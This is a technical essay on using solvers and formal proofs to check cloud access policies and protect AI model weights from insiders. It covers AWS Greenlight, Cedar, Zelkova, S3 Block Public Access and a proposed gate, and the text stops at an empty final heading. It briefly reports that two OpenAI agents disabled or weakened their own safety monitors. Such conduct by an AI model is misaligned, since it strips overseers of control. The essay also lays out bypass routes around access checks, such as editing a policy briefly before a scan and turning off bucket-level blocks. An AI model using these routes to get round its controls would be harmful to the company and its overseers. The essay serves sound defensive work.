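In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which adds a solver to the drafting process. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. A team chooses source materials, such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from them. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds paths by which the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. The approved rules run outside the agent, so the agent can't edit them.

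According to Dickson, the solver examines every order in which an agent could call its tools and looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Permission to fetch the weights and permission to decrypt with K are one such pair. However, Greenlight governs agents' tool calls, and neither Dickson nor Pogorelec describes it as a check on the policies that give employees access to buckets and keys.

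In *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, its press release for the Chinese market, AWS promises that agents will always stay within the boundaries set for them, and bases this on mathematical proof. Dickson argues more cautiously in CBINEWS that the mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. He credits AWS with documenting such limits frankly, including that a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another.

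AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, also seems to expect that customers will struggle to supply the rules alone. He told consultants and resellers that customers "need your help" and urged them to contribute their knowledge of each customer's business (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*).

Rules drafted from records of past tool calls may permit things agents should never have been able to do, because the records include those actions too. If Trainer had been decrypting the weights for months because of Ben's mistake, a model could easily treat this as normal practice and draft a rule that permits it. Greenlight also proposes new rules from recent activity after it goes into use, so the people approving them will repeatedly have to judge whether that activity should have been allowed.

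### Well-formed rules that are wrong

AWS's bank has a rule that agents may issue refunds only during business hours, and only up to $2,500. The drafting tool turns it into a policy that permits refunds meeting both conditions:

```
permit   issue_refund
when     the time is between 9:00 and 17:00
when     the amount is at most 2,500
```

This is correct as long as no other policy permits refunds, because a call needs only one matching permit. If somebody later adds a policy that permits refunds for premium customers, agents can refund those customers at midnight, despite the word "only". A policy that forbids refunds outside business hours would have prevented this, because in Dogwood, as in AWS's access policies, a prohibition overrides any permission. The compiler would accept either policy.

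Another of the bank's rules requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. The generated policy checks for an approval from the last 30 minutes with the same charge number as the refund. Without the charge number condition, the policy would still be well formed, but one approval would cover every large refund for the next half hour. A rule that two people must approve each download of the weights could fail in the same way if an approval for a small test file also counted for the full model.

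A single word sometimes determines whether a policy enforces its intended limit. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent with a $5,000 transfer limit sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. If the policy adds up responses, meaning completed transfers, the total is still zero and all three go through. If it adds up requests, it blocks the third. A policy author who assumes transfers happen one after another would see no difference between the two versions.

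The English rule can also be ambiguous. AWS points out that "No more than three transfers per hour" could limit each caller or each account. A human or machine translator has to guess which is meant, and the compiler will accept either guess. AWS acknowledges that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

### Checking a rule before relying on it

One remedy is to look at what the rule does instead of how it reads. Suppose a model drafts this rule for the AI developer, from the sentence "Only the serving machines may decrypt the weights":

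```
forbid   Decrypt   key/K
         unless the principal matches Server*
```

The wildcard is easy to overlook, but if the company has the solver list a few principals that the rule exempts, it may return `Server`, `Server2` and `Server-debug`. An engineer who knows that staff use `Server-debug` to investigate faults will see the problem, even if they cannot read the formula. The company should also use the solver to check that the rule forbids at least one request, because every policy satisfies a rule that forbids nothing.

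The company can also collect sample requests and have the people who understand the system label them before anybody writes the rule:

| Sample request | Should the rule forbid it? | Does "Trainer may never decrypt with K" forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer decrypts with K | Yes | Yes |
| Trainer decrypts with D | No | No |
| Server decrypts with K | No | No |
| Trainer decrypts with K2, the next model's key | Yes | No |

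The last row shows that the rule is too narrow. In another product, AWS uses a related logic-based method to check the accuracy of a language model's answers. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy, and introduces a process for improving policies with tests that customers write in ordinary language.

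Before enforcing a policy that controls agents, the company can test it on real traffic. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode that records what a policy would decide. This should quickly expose a policy that blocks legitimate work, but is much less likely to expose one that permits too much, for the same reason that replaying old requests would have missed Ben's mistake.

A second author can find errors that the first would never think to test. Two people write the rule separately, without seeing each other's version, and a solver compares the results in the same way that it compares two policies. Let F1 and F2 be the requests that each version forbids:

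```
F1:   p = "Trainer"  ∧  a = "Decrypt"  ∧  r = "key/K"
F2:   p ≠ "Server"   ∧  a = "Decrypt"  ∧  (r = "key/K"  ∨  r = "key/K2")
```

The formula `F1 ∧ ¬F2` has no solution, so the second version forbids everything that the first does. But `F2 ∧ ¬F1` has several solutions, so the second version also forbids some requests that the first does not, including KeyAdmin decrypting with K and Trainer decrypting with K2. The people writing the rule can now decide whether to forbid each of these requests without arguing about the rule's wording.

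The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both authors made. Neither formula above mentions grants, so both would miss an edit that let Trainer create a grant on K. Two drafts are especially likely to share an omission if they come from the same language model, or from people who learned the system from the same out-of-date document. The second author should preferably have different knowledge from the first, such as an engineer who runs the serving machines. It should not be Ben, because he would probably write the rule with the same belief about `key/*` that led him to write the faulty statement.

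## Checking every change before it takes effect

A well-written rule protects nothing if Ben can save an edit without checking it against the rule. A company can run the check in four places, which differ mainly in who can avoid it:

| Where the check runs | What it can stop | Who can go round it |
|---|---|---|
| In the author's editor, as an option | Mistakes by authors who choose to run it | The author |
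| In a deployment pipeline | Bad changes that go through the pipeline | Anybody who can edit policies directly, or who controls the pipeline |
| In a scan after the change | Further use of access that is already open | Anybody who finishes before the scan |
| Inside the service that accepts the change | Every change of the kinds it covers | Anybody who can switch it off |

### Editors and pipelines

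Developers can run AWS's custom policy checks on their own computers. Ben would learn of a mistake within moments, while he still remembers what he was trying to do. But he could ignore the result or never run the checks.

A deployment pipeline is a series of automated steps that turns files in a code repository into live settings. In a demonstration by AWS, developers keep their policies there. When somebody proposes a change, the pipeline compares it with a reference policy and looks for actions on a list of sensitive ones. If either check fails, the pipeline posts the result as a comment on the proposal, which the team uses to decide whether to accept the change. The pipeline also checks accepted changes and deploys them only if they pass.

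This catches honest mistakes by everyone who uses the pipeline. Ben could still avoid it by editing Trainer's policy in AWS's web console. To prevent that, the company would have to take away his permission to edit policies and give it to the pipeline alone. Every policy change would then have to go through the pipeline, and an attacker who controlled the pipeline could do as much as one who held the permission. In the demonstration, the reference policy and the list of sensitive actions are stored in an ordinary bucket. Anybody who can write to that bucket could delete an action from the list and then propose a policy that allows it.

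### What an insider can do before a scan

IAM Access Analyzer's findings appear only after an edit has taken effect. AWS gives these delays:

| Type of finding | Change | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| External access | A resource's policy | Up to 30 minutes |
| External access | A resource control policy | Up to 24 hours, because the change does not trigger a new scan |
| Internal access | Any relevant policy | Until the next scan, with no interval stated |

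Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and an insider who can already decrypt with K also has permission to edit the bucket's policy. The insider adds a statement that allows the download, copies the files in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second, and then restores the old policy. If the scan checks only the restored version, it produces no finding. During a 24-hour delay, the same connection could transfer the weights more than 50 times.

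AWS's activity records might still show both edits, but someone would have to look for them. An external finding also doesn't show whether anyone used the access, because the service produces it without examining access logs.

### Block Public Access

The best-documented check built into a service is Block Public Access in S3, AWS's storage service. When somebody submits a bucket policy, S3 checks whether it is public, meaning that it admits anyone beyond the accounts and networks it names as trusted. If it is, S3 rejects the request. According to AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access*, S3 blocks the entire update, so harmless statements in the same policy don't take effect either.

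In one of AWS's examples, S3 rejects a policy that admits only a user named Alice in the finance department who has signed in with a second factor and is connecting over an encrypted link from one private IP address. S3 rejects it because an outsider could create a user named Alice in their own AWS account and meet every condition.

The check has to be fast because the person changing the policy is waiting for the result. Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) report that Block Public Access, part of S3's authorisation system, analyses millions of policies a day. The tool first reduces each policy to the part that concerns untrusted access. It can usually tell from the text of that part that the policy is safe, without calling a solver. When D'Antoni and colleagues tested policies with IP addresses, the version with fewer timeouts took 8 milliseconds on average and finished within 709 milliseconds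 for 99.99% of policies.

S3 is sometimes stricter than IAM Access Analyzer. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 treats a policy as public if it allows strangers an action that S3 doesn't support, because S3 might support it later.

Rejecting new policies does not affect public policies already in place, so a separate setting covers those. When the setting is on and a bucket has a public policy, S3 admits only AWS services and authorised users from the owner's account. The policy does not change, so the bucket becomes public again if somebody removes the setting.

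AWS has switched Block Public Access on for all new buckets since April 2023. Who can switch it off depends on the level at which the customer has set it:

| Level | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|
| One bucket | Anybody with permission to change the bucket's settings, which the bucket's own policy can grant |
| One account | Anybody with permission to change the account's settings |
| Whole organisation | Anybody who can manage the organisation's policies |

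If the check is enabled only on a single bucket, someone with permission to edit only that bucket's policy can get around it. They can first submit a policy that lets them change the bucket's settings, which S3 accepts because the policy isn't public. They can then turn the check off and submit a public policy. AWS therefore recommends enabling the check for the whole account, so that S3 continues to block public policies even if somebody disables the check on the bucket.

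In November 2025, AWS began letting customers enforce S3 Block Public Access across a whole organisation, and new accounts inherit the setting automatically (AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025)). An account administrator who tries to change it sees an error message. Fewer people can turn the setting off when it is controlled at a higher level, though someone can still do so at every level.

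Customers can also fail to notice that nobody has turned on the account-level public access block. AWS Config has a rule that checks this setting, but according to AWS's *s3-account-level-public-access-blocks*, the rule returns "INSUFFICIENT_DATA" instead of a failure when the block is off. A security team that looked only for failures would overlook the account.

Block Public Access would not have stopped Ben's edit. It checks policies attached to storage, and AWS tells customers to inspect identity-based policies and key policies separately. The edit also gave access to a colleague, which doesn't qualify as public access. An AI developer that wants to check policy changes affecting its model weights before they take effect has to build its own gate.

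### Granting only what one already has

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, can block access-policy changes without using a solver. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, users can create a role, edit it or assign it to somebody only if they already have every permission in it. Kubernetes enforces this rule in the interface that receives the changes, so it applies whichever program the user edits with.

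If a group of users is bound by this rule, no sequence of role edits by its members can give the group a permission that none of them had at the start, because each role they create or assign contains only permissions that one of them already has.

AWS lets Ben grant permissions that he doesn't have. Under the Kubernetes rule, he could not have allowed Trainer to decrypt with K. But he also couldn't grant Server that permission unless the company first gave it to him. The company would then have to trust its policy administrators with the weights, which it has tried to avoid.

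The rule also doesn't stop one person from getting two permissions that are meant to be held separately. A colleague who may fetch the weight files could give Ana that permission, and another who may decrypt with K could give her permission to decrypt. Both colleagues would be following the rule, and Ana could then read the weights by herself.

Kubernetes has several ways to get around the check. Users with the `escalate` permission can put any permission in a role, and those with `bind` can assign roles whose permissions they lack. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* adds that members of the `system:masters` group bypass all permission checks, even if their roles are removed. Administrators need an account in this group to create the first roles. A user allowed to start programs in one part of the system can run them under any service account there, much as Cleo can use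 Server's permissions by installing software.

### A gate for the weights

The AI developer wants to enforce the person rule, which forbids any one person from being able both to fetch the weight files and to decrypt with K. It writes a program called Gate and makes it the only principal that can change policies. A service control policy denies such changes to every other role. When Ben wants to edit a policy, he sends Gate a proposal, and Gate takes these steps:

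1. It collects every policy that affects the bucket, the key or the roles, together with the list of people and the roles each can use.
2. It makes the proposed change in a copy.
3. It works out what each person could reach under the copy and uses the solver to look for violations. It also checks that Server can still read the weights.
4. It records the proposal, the author, the versions of the policies and rules, and the result.
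5. If the copy passes, it makes the change in the real system. Otherwise it sends Ben the counterexample.

S is the current state of all the policies and roles, and d(S) is the state after change d. Gate accepts d only if the rule holds in d(S). So if the rule holds at the start and every change goes through Gate, the rule holds after every change. Amazon already does something similar for its own service control policies by checking their effect on each role before applying them.

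The rule doesn't hold at the start, because Ana and Cleo both break it. Gate removes Ana's ability as KeyAdmin to rewrite K's key policy. She can only propose a new version, and Gate would reject one that let Trainer decrypt. But Cleo can still copy the weights by changing the serving software, which takes no policy change. Before switching Gate on, the company must require a second person to approve each release of that software. Otherwise the rule would still be broken, and Gate would reject every proposal, however harmless.

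After this, Ben proposes his original statement, `key/*`. Gate finds that Ana could fetch a weight file as Trainer and decrypt it with K, so it rejects the statement. Ben changes the statement to `key/D`, and Gate accepts it.

### Two changes at once

Gate can still fail if it handles two proposals at the same time. Suppose the company has moved the configuration files elsewhere and Trainer now has neither permission. One engineer proposes a bucket policy that lets Trainer fetch the weight files. Ben proposes an identity-based policy that lets Trainer decrypt with K.

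| Step | Bucket proposal | Key proposal | What Trainer can really do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate copies the policies | | Neither |
| 2 | | Gate copies the policies | Neither |
| 3 | Passes: Trainer could only fetch | | Neither |
| 4 | | Passes: Trainer could only decrypt | Neither |
| 5 | Gate makes the change | | Fetch |
| 6 | | Gate makes the change | Fetch and decrypt |

Both proofs are correct, but each describes a state that no longer exists once both changes have taken effect. Database designers call this write skew. Checking for other edits to the same policy in the meantime would not help, because the proposals edit different policies.

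The simplest remedy is to handle one proposal at a time. Gate takes about 72 seconds to recheck one role among 200 principals, so it could handle about 1,200 such changes a day. A busier company could number each state of the system and let Gate check several proposals in parallel. Just before making a change, Gate would compare the current number with that of the copy it checked, and start again if they differed. The comparison and the change must happen as one step, or another change could take effect between them.

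*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a program that makes a similar comparison for AI agents that manage cloud systems. The program verifies a signed certificate for the agent's change, checks whether the live system has drifted, and obtains temporary AWS credentials. Validating the certificate took less than 0.3 milliseconds and getting the credentials took 105 milliseconds, which is short compared with a minute of solving. Set-ups that only recorded changes were faster, but they didn't stop agents from bypassing the checks.

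The company can also avoid the race by choosing a rule that concerns only one permission, such as "Only Server may decrypt with K." Ben's proposal would then fail whatever happened to the bucket, but this stricter rule also forbids harmless combinations. Some properties need no second check because they remain true when administrators add to a policy. Gheorghiu proves this for the properties in that theory, so two additions could not break one together. But additions can break most prohibitions on access.

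Changes also take time to spread. AWS warns that an account's Block Public Access settings may not take effect in every region at once. If removing a permission took as long, Gate could remove Trainer's access to the bucket and then grant Trainer the key, briefly leaving it with both. Gate should therefore wait until a removal has taken effect everywhere before making a change that relies on it.

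### Unknown answers and emergencies

If the solver runs out of time, Gate should refuse the change. Otherwise a dishonest insider could get an unsafe policy approved by filling it with long wildcard chains, like those that leading solvers failed on in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so that the solver times out. A refusal usually does little harm because the existing policies, which have already passed the check, stay in force.

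Holding up a change at the verification gate could do serious harm if the change was meant to shut out an attacker. The gate can accept an added deny or a removed allow without calling a solver, because neither can break a safety invariant. Such edits might still stop the company's product from working, so a person should decide whether the change is worth the outage.

Many other emergencies can go through Gate. For example, if somebody accidentally removes Server's access to K, the proposal to restore it will pass. The company needs another way in only if Gate has failed or one of its rules is wrong. It could keep an emergency role that two people must unlock together, that expires after an hour, and that alerts the security team. Afterwards, Gate should recheck the whole system before it accepts another proposal, because the company has no proof that the rule holds until that check passes.

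Undoing a change can also be dangerous. Suppose Trainer could fetch the weight files last week but not decrypt them, and now it can decrypt but not fetch. Restoring last week's bucket policy would give it both permissions, although the rule held last week and holds today. Gate has to check a restored policy like any other change. AWS settings can also revert. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*, detaching an organisation's Block Public Access policy returns each account to its previous settings, so an account that previously had Block Public Access off would have it off again.

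### Changes that leave the policies alone

People can alter access without editing a policy:

| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a tag | Trainer may decrypt with any key tagged `training`, and somebody puts that tag on K | Trainer can decrypt the weights |
| Adding a group member | Members of a group may act as Trainer, and somebody adds an engineer who can already decrypt with K | The engineer can read the weights |
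| Creating a grant | KeyAdmin creates a grant that lets Trainer use K | Trainer can decrypt the weights |
| Moving a file | Server saves a decrypted copy in another bucket | Anybody with access to that bucket can read the weights |

Kubernetes has similar problems. A user who can change the labels on part of the system may be able to loosen its security settings. An attacker who can create an account with the same name as a deleted one gains the old account's permissions.

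Gate can treat new grants and group members as policy changes, provided that only Gate has permission to add them. For tags, it can instead allow for every possible value. If the formula leaves K's tag as an unknown, the solver can set it to `training` and find that Trainer could decrypt with K. Gate would then reject the policy that relies on the tag, unless the company had given only Gate permission to tag K. Similarly, if the formula leaves the time open, a permission that begins next March counts as a violation today.

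Moved files are harder, because every rule about `weights/*` and K remains true after Server saves a copy elsewhere. The company can restrict where Server may write, by looking for a file that Server can save and another principal can read:

```
Allowed(Server, PutObject, file, c1)
   ∧  p ≠ "Server"  ∧  Allowed(p, GetObject, file, c2)
```

If the formula has no solution, Server can't pass the weights on through a bucket. But engineers probably need to read the logs that Server writes, and that access would give the formula a solution. The company would have to make an exception for the logs and keep the weights out of them some other way, such as by limiting their size.

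A regular scan is still useful alongside Gate because it can compare the live policies, tags, groups and grants with Gate's last record. Any difference means somebody made a change without going through Gate, even if the change broke no rule.

### Protecting the gate from its administrators

Gate can change every policy, so anybody who can act as Gate or install software on it can reach the weights. Anybody who can edit its rules can reach them too, by removing the rule that forbids the access before proposing it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two agents disabled or weakened OpenAI's monitoring during internal coding jobs that October. This is a reason to put AI agents' changes through the gate too.

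Gate can check edits to its own rules by comparing the old and new versions, as a solver compares two drafts of a rule. If the new version forbids everything the old one did, Gate can accept it after confirming that the current policies satisfy it and that Server can still work. Otherwise, Gate should show a newly permitted request to two people who don't administer the policies and ask both to approve. The same method works for a reference policy, where the danger is that the new version allows something the old one didn't.

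Changes to the checking program itself are harder to judge, since a single altered line could make it accept everything. One approach is to write checks in a restricted language that a solver can analyse. *ControlsDSL* (2026) presents such a language for controls, which test whether cloud settings comply with a company's rules. For each control, a tool lists readable scenarios that together cover every possible input, with the expected result for each. A reviewer could use these to see whether a new version accepts something it shouldn't. The researchers tried the language on 397 controls that AWS uses.

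The company should also add a rule that no single person can change Gate's software, its rules, or the service control policy that makes Gate the only editor. Gate can enforce this rule like any other, so it would reject a proposal to let Cleo install new versions of Gate by herself.

Some people will always remain outside Gate's control. Service control policies don't restrict an organisation's management account, the AWS account used to administer all the others. Somebody must also be able to repair Gate if one of its own rules blocks every change. The company can divide this power, for example by giving one person the management account's password and another the device for its second sign-in factor, but no solver can check that the two never share them.

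## What a proof about access depends on

Gate accepts a change when the solver finds that none of its formulas for a violation has a solution. That result is a fact about formulas. Even if the company has written the right rule, five more things must be true before it follows that no one person can read the weights:

1. Gate has collected every policy that affects them.
2. The formulas mean the same as the policies.
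3. The solver has answered correctly.
4. The program that decides real requests behaves as the formulas describe.
5. Nobody can get the weights without making a request that the policies govern.

### Collecting every policy

If Gate misses a deny statement, it may report access that AWS refuses, and Ben will probably complain about the false alarm. If it misses something that grants access, it may approve a dangerous change, and nobody will have a reason to complain. Grants on keys are easy to miss because they aren't policies. If Gate doesn't read them, the solver may report that Trainer can't decrypt the weights even though a grant lets it. Gate could also miss policies because it lacks permission to read one of the company's accounts, so it should refuse every change if any part of the collection fails.

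The published proofs help little here because they start from policies already collected. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the engine that decides whether to allow requests to AWS. The engine's main function receives a list of policies and a request. The proof covers what the function does with the list, but not whether the list is complete.

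Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, has a stronger result for one step, choosing which policies to evaluate. To save time, Cedar can evaluate only the policies relevant to a request's principal and resource. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof that leaving out the others never changes the decision. The application still has to supply the full set of policies for Cedar to choose from.

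The company can use AWS's activity records to look for omissions in Gate's model. Any request that AWS allowed should satisfy Gate's formula for allowed requests. If one doesn't, the formula omits or misrepresents a policy. This test takes little effort, but it can't reveal access that nobody has used yet.

### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

A translation into logic can contain small errors, such as mishandling a missing condition key. Amazon designed Cedar so that its developers could prove the translation correct. They wanted the analysis to be sound and also complete, meaning that every violation it reports could really happen. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) say in *Cedar* that no earlier policy language had a sound and complete translation that a solver could always decide.

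Cedar's designers achieved this partly by leaving features out. Cedar has no loops, so each policy becomes a formula of limited size. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that policies can't change any data, so people can reason about them in any order. Cedar also lacks regular expressions and floating-point numbers, according to AWS, so policy writers have to use the `*` wildcard and decimals of up to four places instead. By contrast, the policy language Rego allows recursive rules. Rego is based on Datalog, an older language, and no program can determine in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

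Cedar also relies on a schema, a file that lists the types of principal and resource, their attributes, and the actions that apply to them. Suppose the AI developer used Cedar to protect its keys and wrote this rule:

```
forbid   decrypt   any key
when     key.project == "weights"  and  the principal is not Server
```

If the record for K has no `project` attribute, the condition causes an error. Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, so the prohibition doesn't apply and Trainer can use K if any other policy permits it. Cedar's developers once rejected a change to its syntax because it might have made customers' existing prohibitions fail in this way.

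Cedar's validator, which checks policies against the schema, prevents some of these errors. If the schema marks `project` as optional, the validator rejects the rule until its author adds a test that the attribute exists. The solver can then detect that the rule doesn't protect a key without the attribute. But if the schema marks `project` as required and somebody creates K without it, both the validator and the solver will pass a rule that the engine later ignores. According to Cedar's documentation, the analysis covers only requests and data that match the schema, so the application has to check its data too.

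Nested groups caused the designers more trouble. In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, but no team can belong to itself, even indirectly. A solver that doesn't know this may return a counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A. Stating the rule for all possible teams would make the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues noticed that a policy can refer to only finitely many teams, so they state the rule for those alone. Write anc(A) for the set of groups that contain A, directly or indirectly:

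```
B ∈ anc(A)  ∧  A ∈ anc(B)            A is in B, and B is in A
B ∈ anc(A)  ⇒  anc(B) ⊆ anc(A)       whatever contains B also contains A
A ∉ anc(A)                           A does not contain itself
```

The first two lines put A in anc(A), which the third forbids. The solver therefore rejects the impossible counterexample without considering any other team.

In 2024, the proof that the translation is sound and complete existed on paper, and the team was still rewriting it in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Torlak's *SymCert* completes that work, with proofs for both the translation and the step that turns a solver's answer back into a concrete request. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the code that simplifies formulas and handles errors. Using SymCert, modelling and proving five analyses for an AWS service took one working day.

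Cedar's documentation states two theorems about checking that one set of policies allows nothing beyond another. If the check's formula is unsatisfiable, this property holds for every well-formed input. If it is satisfiable, a real exception exists. Readers don't have to trust a single proof checker, because Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists several separately written checkers that accept the whole proof, which is 15.9 million lines long in exported form. The fastest takes under ten seconds.

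### Comparing two Cedar policy sets

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents open-source tools built on this translation. One takes two sets of policies and a schema, and reports whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. It gives a separate answer for each combination of principal type, action and resource type.

In AWS's example, a photo-sharing company tries to make a long policy easier to read by splitting it:

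```
original    permit   view, comment
            when     the user owns the photo, or
                     the file is .png or .jpg and is not private

rewritten   permit   view, comment   when the user owns the photo
            permit   view, comment   when the file is .png or .jpg
            forbid   view, comment   when the photo is private
```

The tool reports that the rewritten set is less permissive for both actions. The prohibition overrides every permission, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. Once the author deletes the prohibition and adds "unless the photo is private" to the second permission, the tool reports that the sets are equivalent.

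### Why AWS's older language is harder to match

AWS's main policy language also lacks loops and regular expressions, so these omissions don't explain the difference. Customers don't write a schema for it, so a solver may return a meaningless request. Some of its operators also depend on capitalization, missing keys or lists of values.

AWS can't simply remove the awkward parts of its older policy language, because customers' existing policies use them. The language was over 11 years old by 2023 and had features suited only to AWS's own resources (One Cloud Please, *Cedar*, 2023). Even so, Cutler and colleagues translated a sample of policies from it into Cedar by hand and found the work fairly straightforward. A proof that Zelkova's translation is correct may also be feasible, since Amazon now has an exact specification of how its engine evaluates policies.

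Switching to Cedar wouldn't solve the AI developer's problem, because Cedar controls only applications that call it, and AWS's own policy language controls access to the bucket and the key. The company could use Cedar inside Broker to decide who may borrow WeightReader, but it would still need to analyse the AWS policies that let Broker reach the weights.

### Trusting the solver

If the solver reports a violation that doesn't exist, Gate can detect the error by evaluating the supposed counterexample against the policies. But if the solver wrongly reports that a formula has no solution, Gate accepts the change because there is no counterexample to check.

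Researchers regularly find wrong answers in leading solvers. *Once4All* (2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to write generators of test formulas. The tool found 45 bugs, and developers confirmed 43 of them. Four were soundness bugs, in which the solver gave the wrong answer. Three of these were in Z3 and one was in cvc5. Three Z3 bugs, not necessarily the soundness bugs, had existed for more than six years.

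*Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) reports 20 more bugs in each solver from a six-month search. In one case, Z3 returned an invalid solution to a formula that mixed whole numbers with a cosine, a bug its developers quickly fixed. Access policies contain no cosines, and this error would have caused a false alarm rather than a false proof. The two studies show that solvers can be wrong, but they don't measure how often solvers fail on formulas about access.

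Zelkova takes the first answer from several solvers, which increases this risk because one wrong "unsatisfiable" is accepted if it arrives first. Gate could wait until two solvers agree, but it would run more slowly and have to refuse changes that only one solver could analyse in time.

A better safeguard is a proof certificate, a list of the steps by which the solver reached its answer. A much smaller program can check each step without searching for anything. If Ben names only the dataset's key, the certificate could be:

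```
1.   r = "key/D"             given, from Ben's statement
2.   r = "key/K"             given, from the invariant
3.   "key/D" = "key/K"       from 1 and 2
4.   contradiction           the two strings differ
```

Some solvers, including cvc5, can write certificates for a checker to verify. If a bug in the solver produces a bad certificate, the checker will reject it. Formulas with complicated wildcards are harder to certify, because solvers use many specialised shortcuts for strings and the checker needs a rule for each. Certificates can't reveal a bad translation of the policy into a formula, since they start from the formula.

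Even Cedar's analysis doesn't depend on certificates. AWS's announcement of Cedar Analysis says the solver constructs a mathematical proof, but Torlak's account marks the call to the solver as trusted, unlike the parts proved in Lean. The proved parts therefore would not catch a wrong "unsatisfiable" from the solver.

### The engine that decides real requests

AWS has replaced its authorisation engine with one that it proved correct against a specification. According to Chakarov and colleagues, the old Java engine had become hard to change safely because a small mistake could affect so many customers. The replacement took four years.

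The team first wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code. They worked from the old engine's code and documentation. The core of the specification states AWS's rules for allow and deny in a few lines.

The team proved 52 facts about the specification, including that a matching deny always overrides an allow and that two asterisks in a row mean the same as one. These proofs show that the specification has the expected properties, but not that it matches the old engine. To check for a match, they ran both on generated policies and requests, and found 13 differences to correct.

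The specification was too slow for real use. Its rule for matching wildcards is easy to read, but its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The team therefore wrote a faster implementation and proved that each of its methods returns the same result as the specification for every input. The fast wildcard method takes 220 lines, about half of which exist only to help the verifier. The whole implementation has 2,751 lines, and the specification and proofs have 11,570.

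The engine had to run in Java, so the team wrote its own compiler to turn the Dafny code into Java that AWS's engineers could read and review. They tested the compiler extensively but did not prove it correct. The proofs also assume that 1,557 lines of Dafny correctly describe how Java's standard libraries behave, and the verifier relies on an SMT solver.

The final test compared the two engines on real traffic. Throughout 2023 the new engine ran beside the old one without affecting any decision, at first on 0.1% of requests and eventually on all of them. This exposed seven mismatches. One arose because the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the specification, assuming nobody would need them. The old engine kept them and sometimes reached a different decision as a result.

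All seven came from errors or gaps in the specification, not from the proofs or tools. After eight versions, the engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of calls at a billion a second. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024, ran the old one in the background for another month, and found no differences. The new engine is about three times as fast.

This is unusually strong evidence that the engine follows its specification and that the specification preserves the old behaviour. The traffic comparison is weaker evidence about strange requests that only an attacker would send, but the proof also covers those requests.

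Two gaps remain for the AI developer, and the first is between the engine's specification and the formulas Gate uses. Chakarov and colleagues don't describe a proof that connects their specification to Zelkova, and their published outline treats all policies alike, without separate rules for permissions boundaries or control policies. The best evidence on how the engine combines these is still that Barnett and colleagues' model agreed with the engine in tests.

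The second gap is in the services. The storage service has to call the engine before every download and pass it the right principal, resource and conditions. If a programming error let one kind of download skip the call, the engine could not refuse it.

Cedar's developers chose a method that takes less work. They wrote a model in Lean and proved facts about it, then wrote the production engine separately in Rust. Every day they run both on millions of generated inputs and compare the results. By 2024, attempts to prove the model correct had revealed four bugs and testing had revealed 21, including one in an outside package for reading IP addresses. Torlak (2024), in the slides *Cedar*, gives later totals of six and 26. According to Lean's website, Amazon releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and tests are up to date. Testing can miss a difference between the model and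 the Rust code, the kind of mismatch that Amazon's proof for the AWS engine is meant to rule out. But Cedar's team can write ordinary Rust and doesn't need a special compiler.

### Threats outside the policies

Even if the first four assumptions hold, someone may be able to get the weights without breaking a policy:

| Threat | Example | Why the proof doesn't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | An intruder takes over Ana's session and acts as Trainer | The request names Trainer, whoever sends it |
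| Copies elsewhere | A researcher has an old copy of the weights on a workstation | Opening the copy involves no request to AWS |
| Leaking software | A flaw in the serving software lets a customer extract the weights | Server is allowed to read them |
| Physical access | A technician connects a device to a running machine and copies its memory | The engine receives no request |
| The provider's staff | An AWS employee alters the engine or the machines it runs on | The proof assumes that AWS runs the engine unaltered |

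Authorisation always depends on the user having already been identified. According to Cedar's security guide, developers should do this identification separately, before they call Cedar. If the person rule holds, no employee can both fetch and decrypt the weights, so an intruder who takes over one employee's account still can't read them through it. The intruder would need a second account with the missing permission, or control of Server.

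Old copies are a particular problem when a company first introduces a gate. The gate's proof covers only the bucket and K, not a backup that somebody made last year under another key. The company has to find these copies and either delete them or add their locations and keys to the rules.

Server's legitimate use of the weights and a leak both begin with the same permitted request, so a policy can't allow one and block the other. The company can require a second person to approve each release of the serving software, and it can limit how much data may leave the machines. One response to the risk of physical access is the SL5 draft's rule that two people must always be present in the room.

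The company could protect stored files from AWS's staff by encrypting them before upload with a key it keeps outside AWS. But Server has to hold the decrypted weights in memory while the model runs. If Server runs on AWS's machines, the company still has to rely on AWS to prevent AWS's staff from accessing the weights.

### Whether formal proof is necessary

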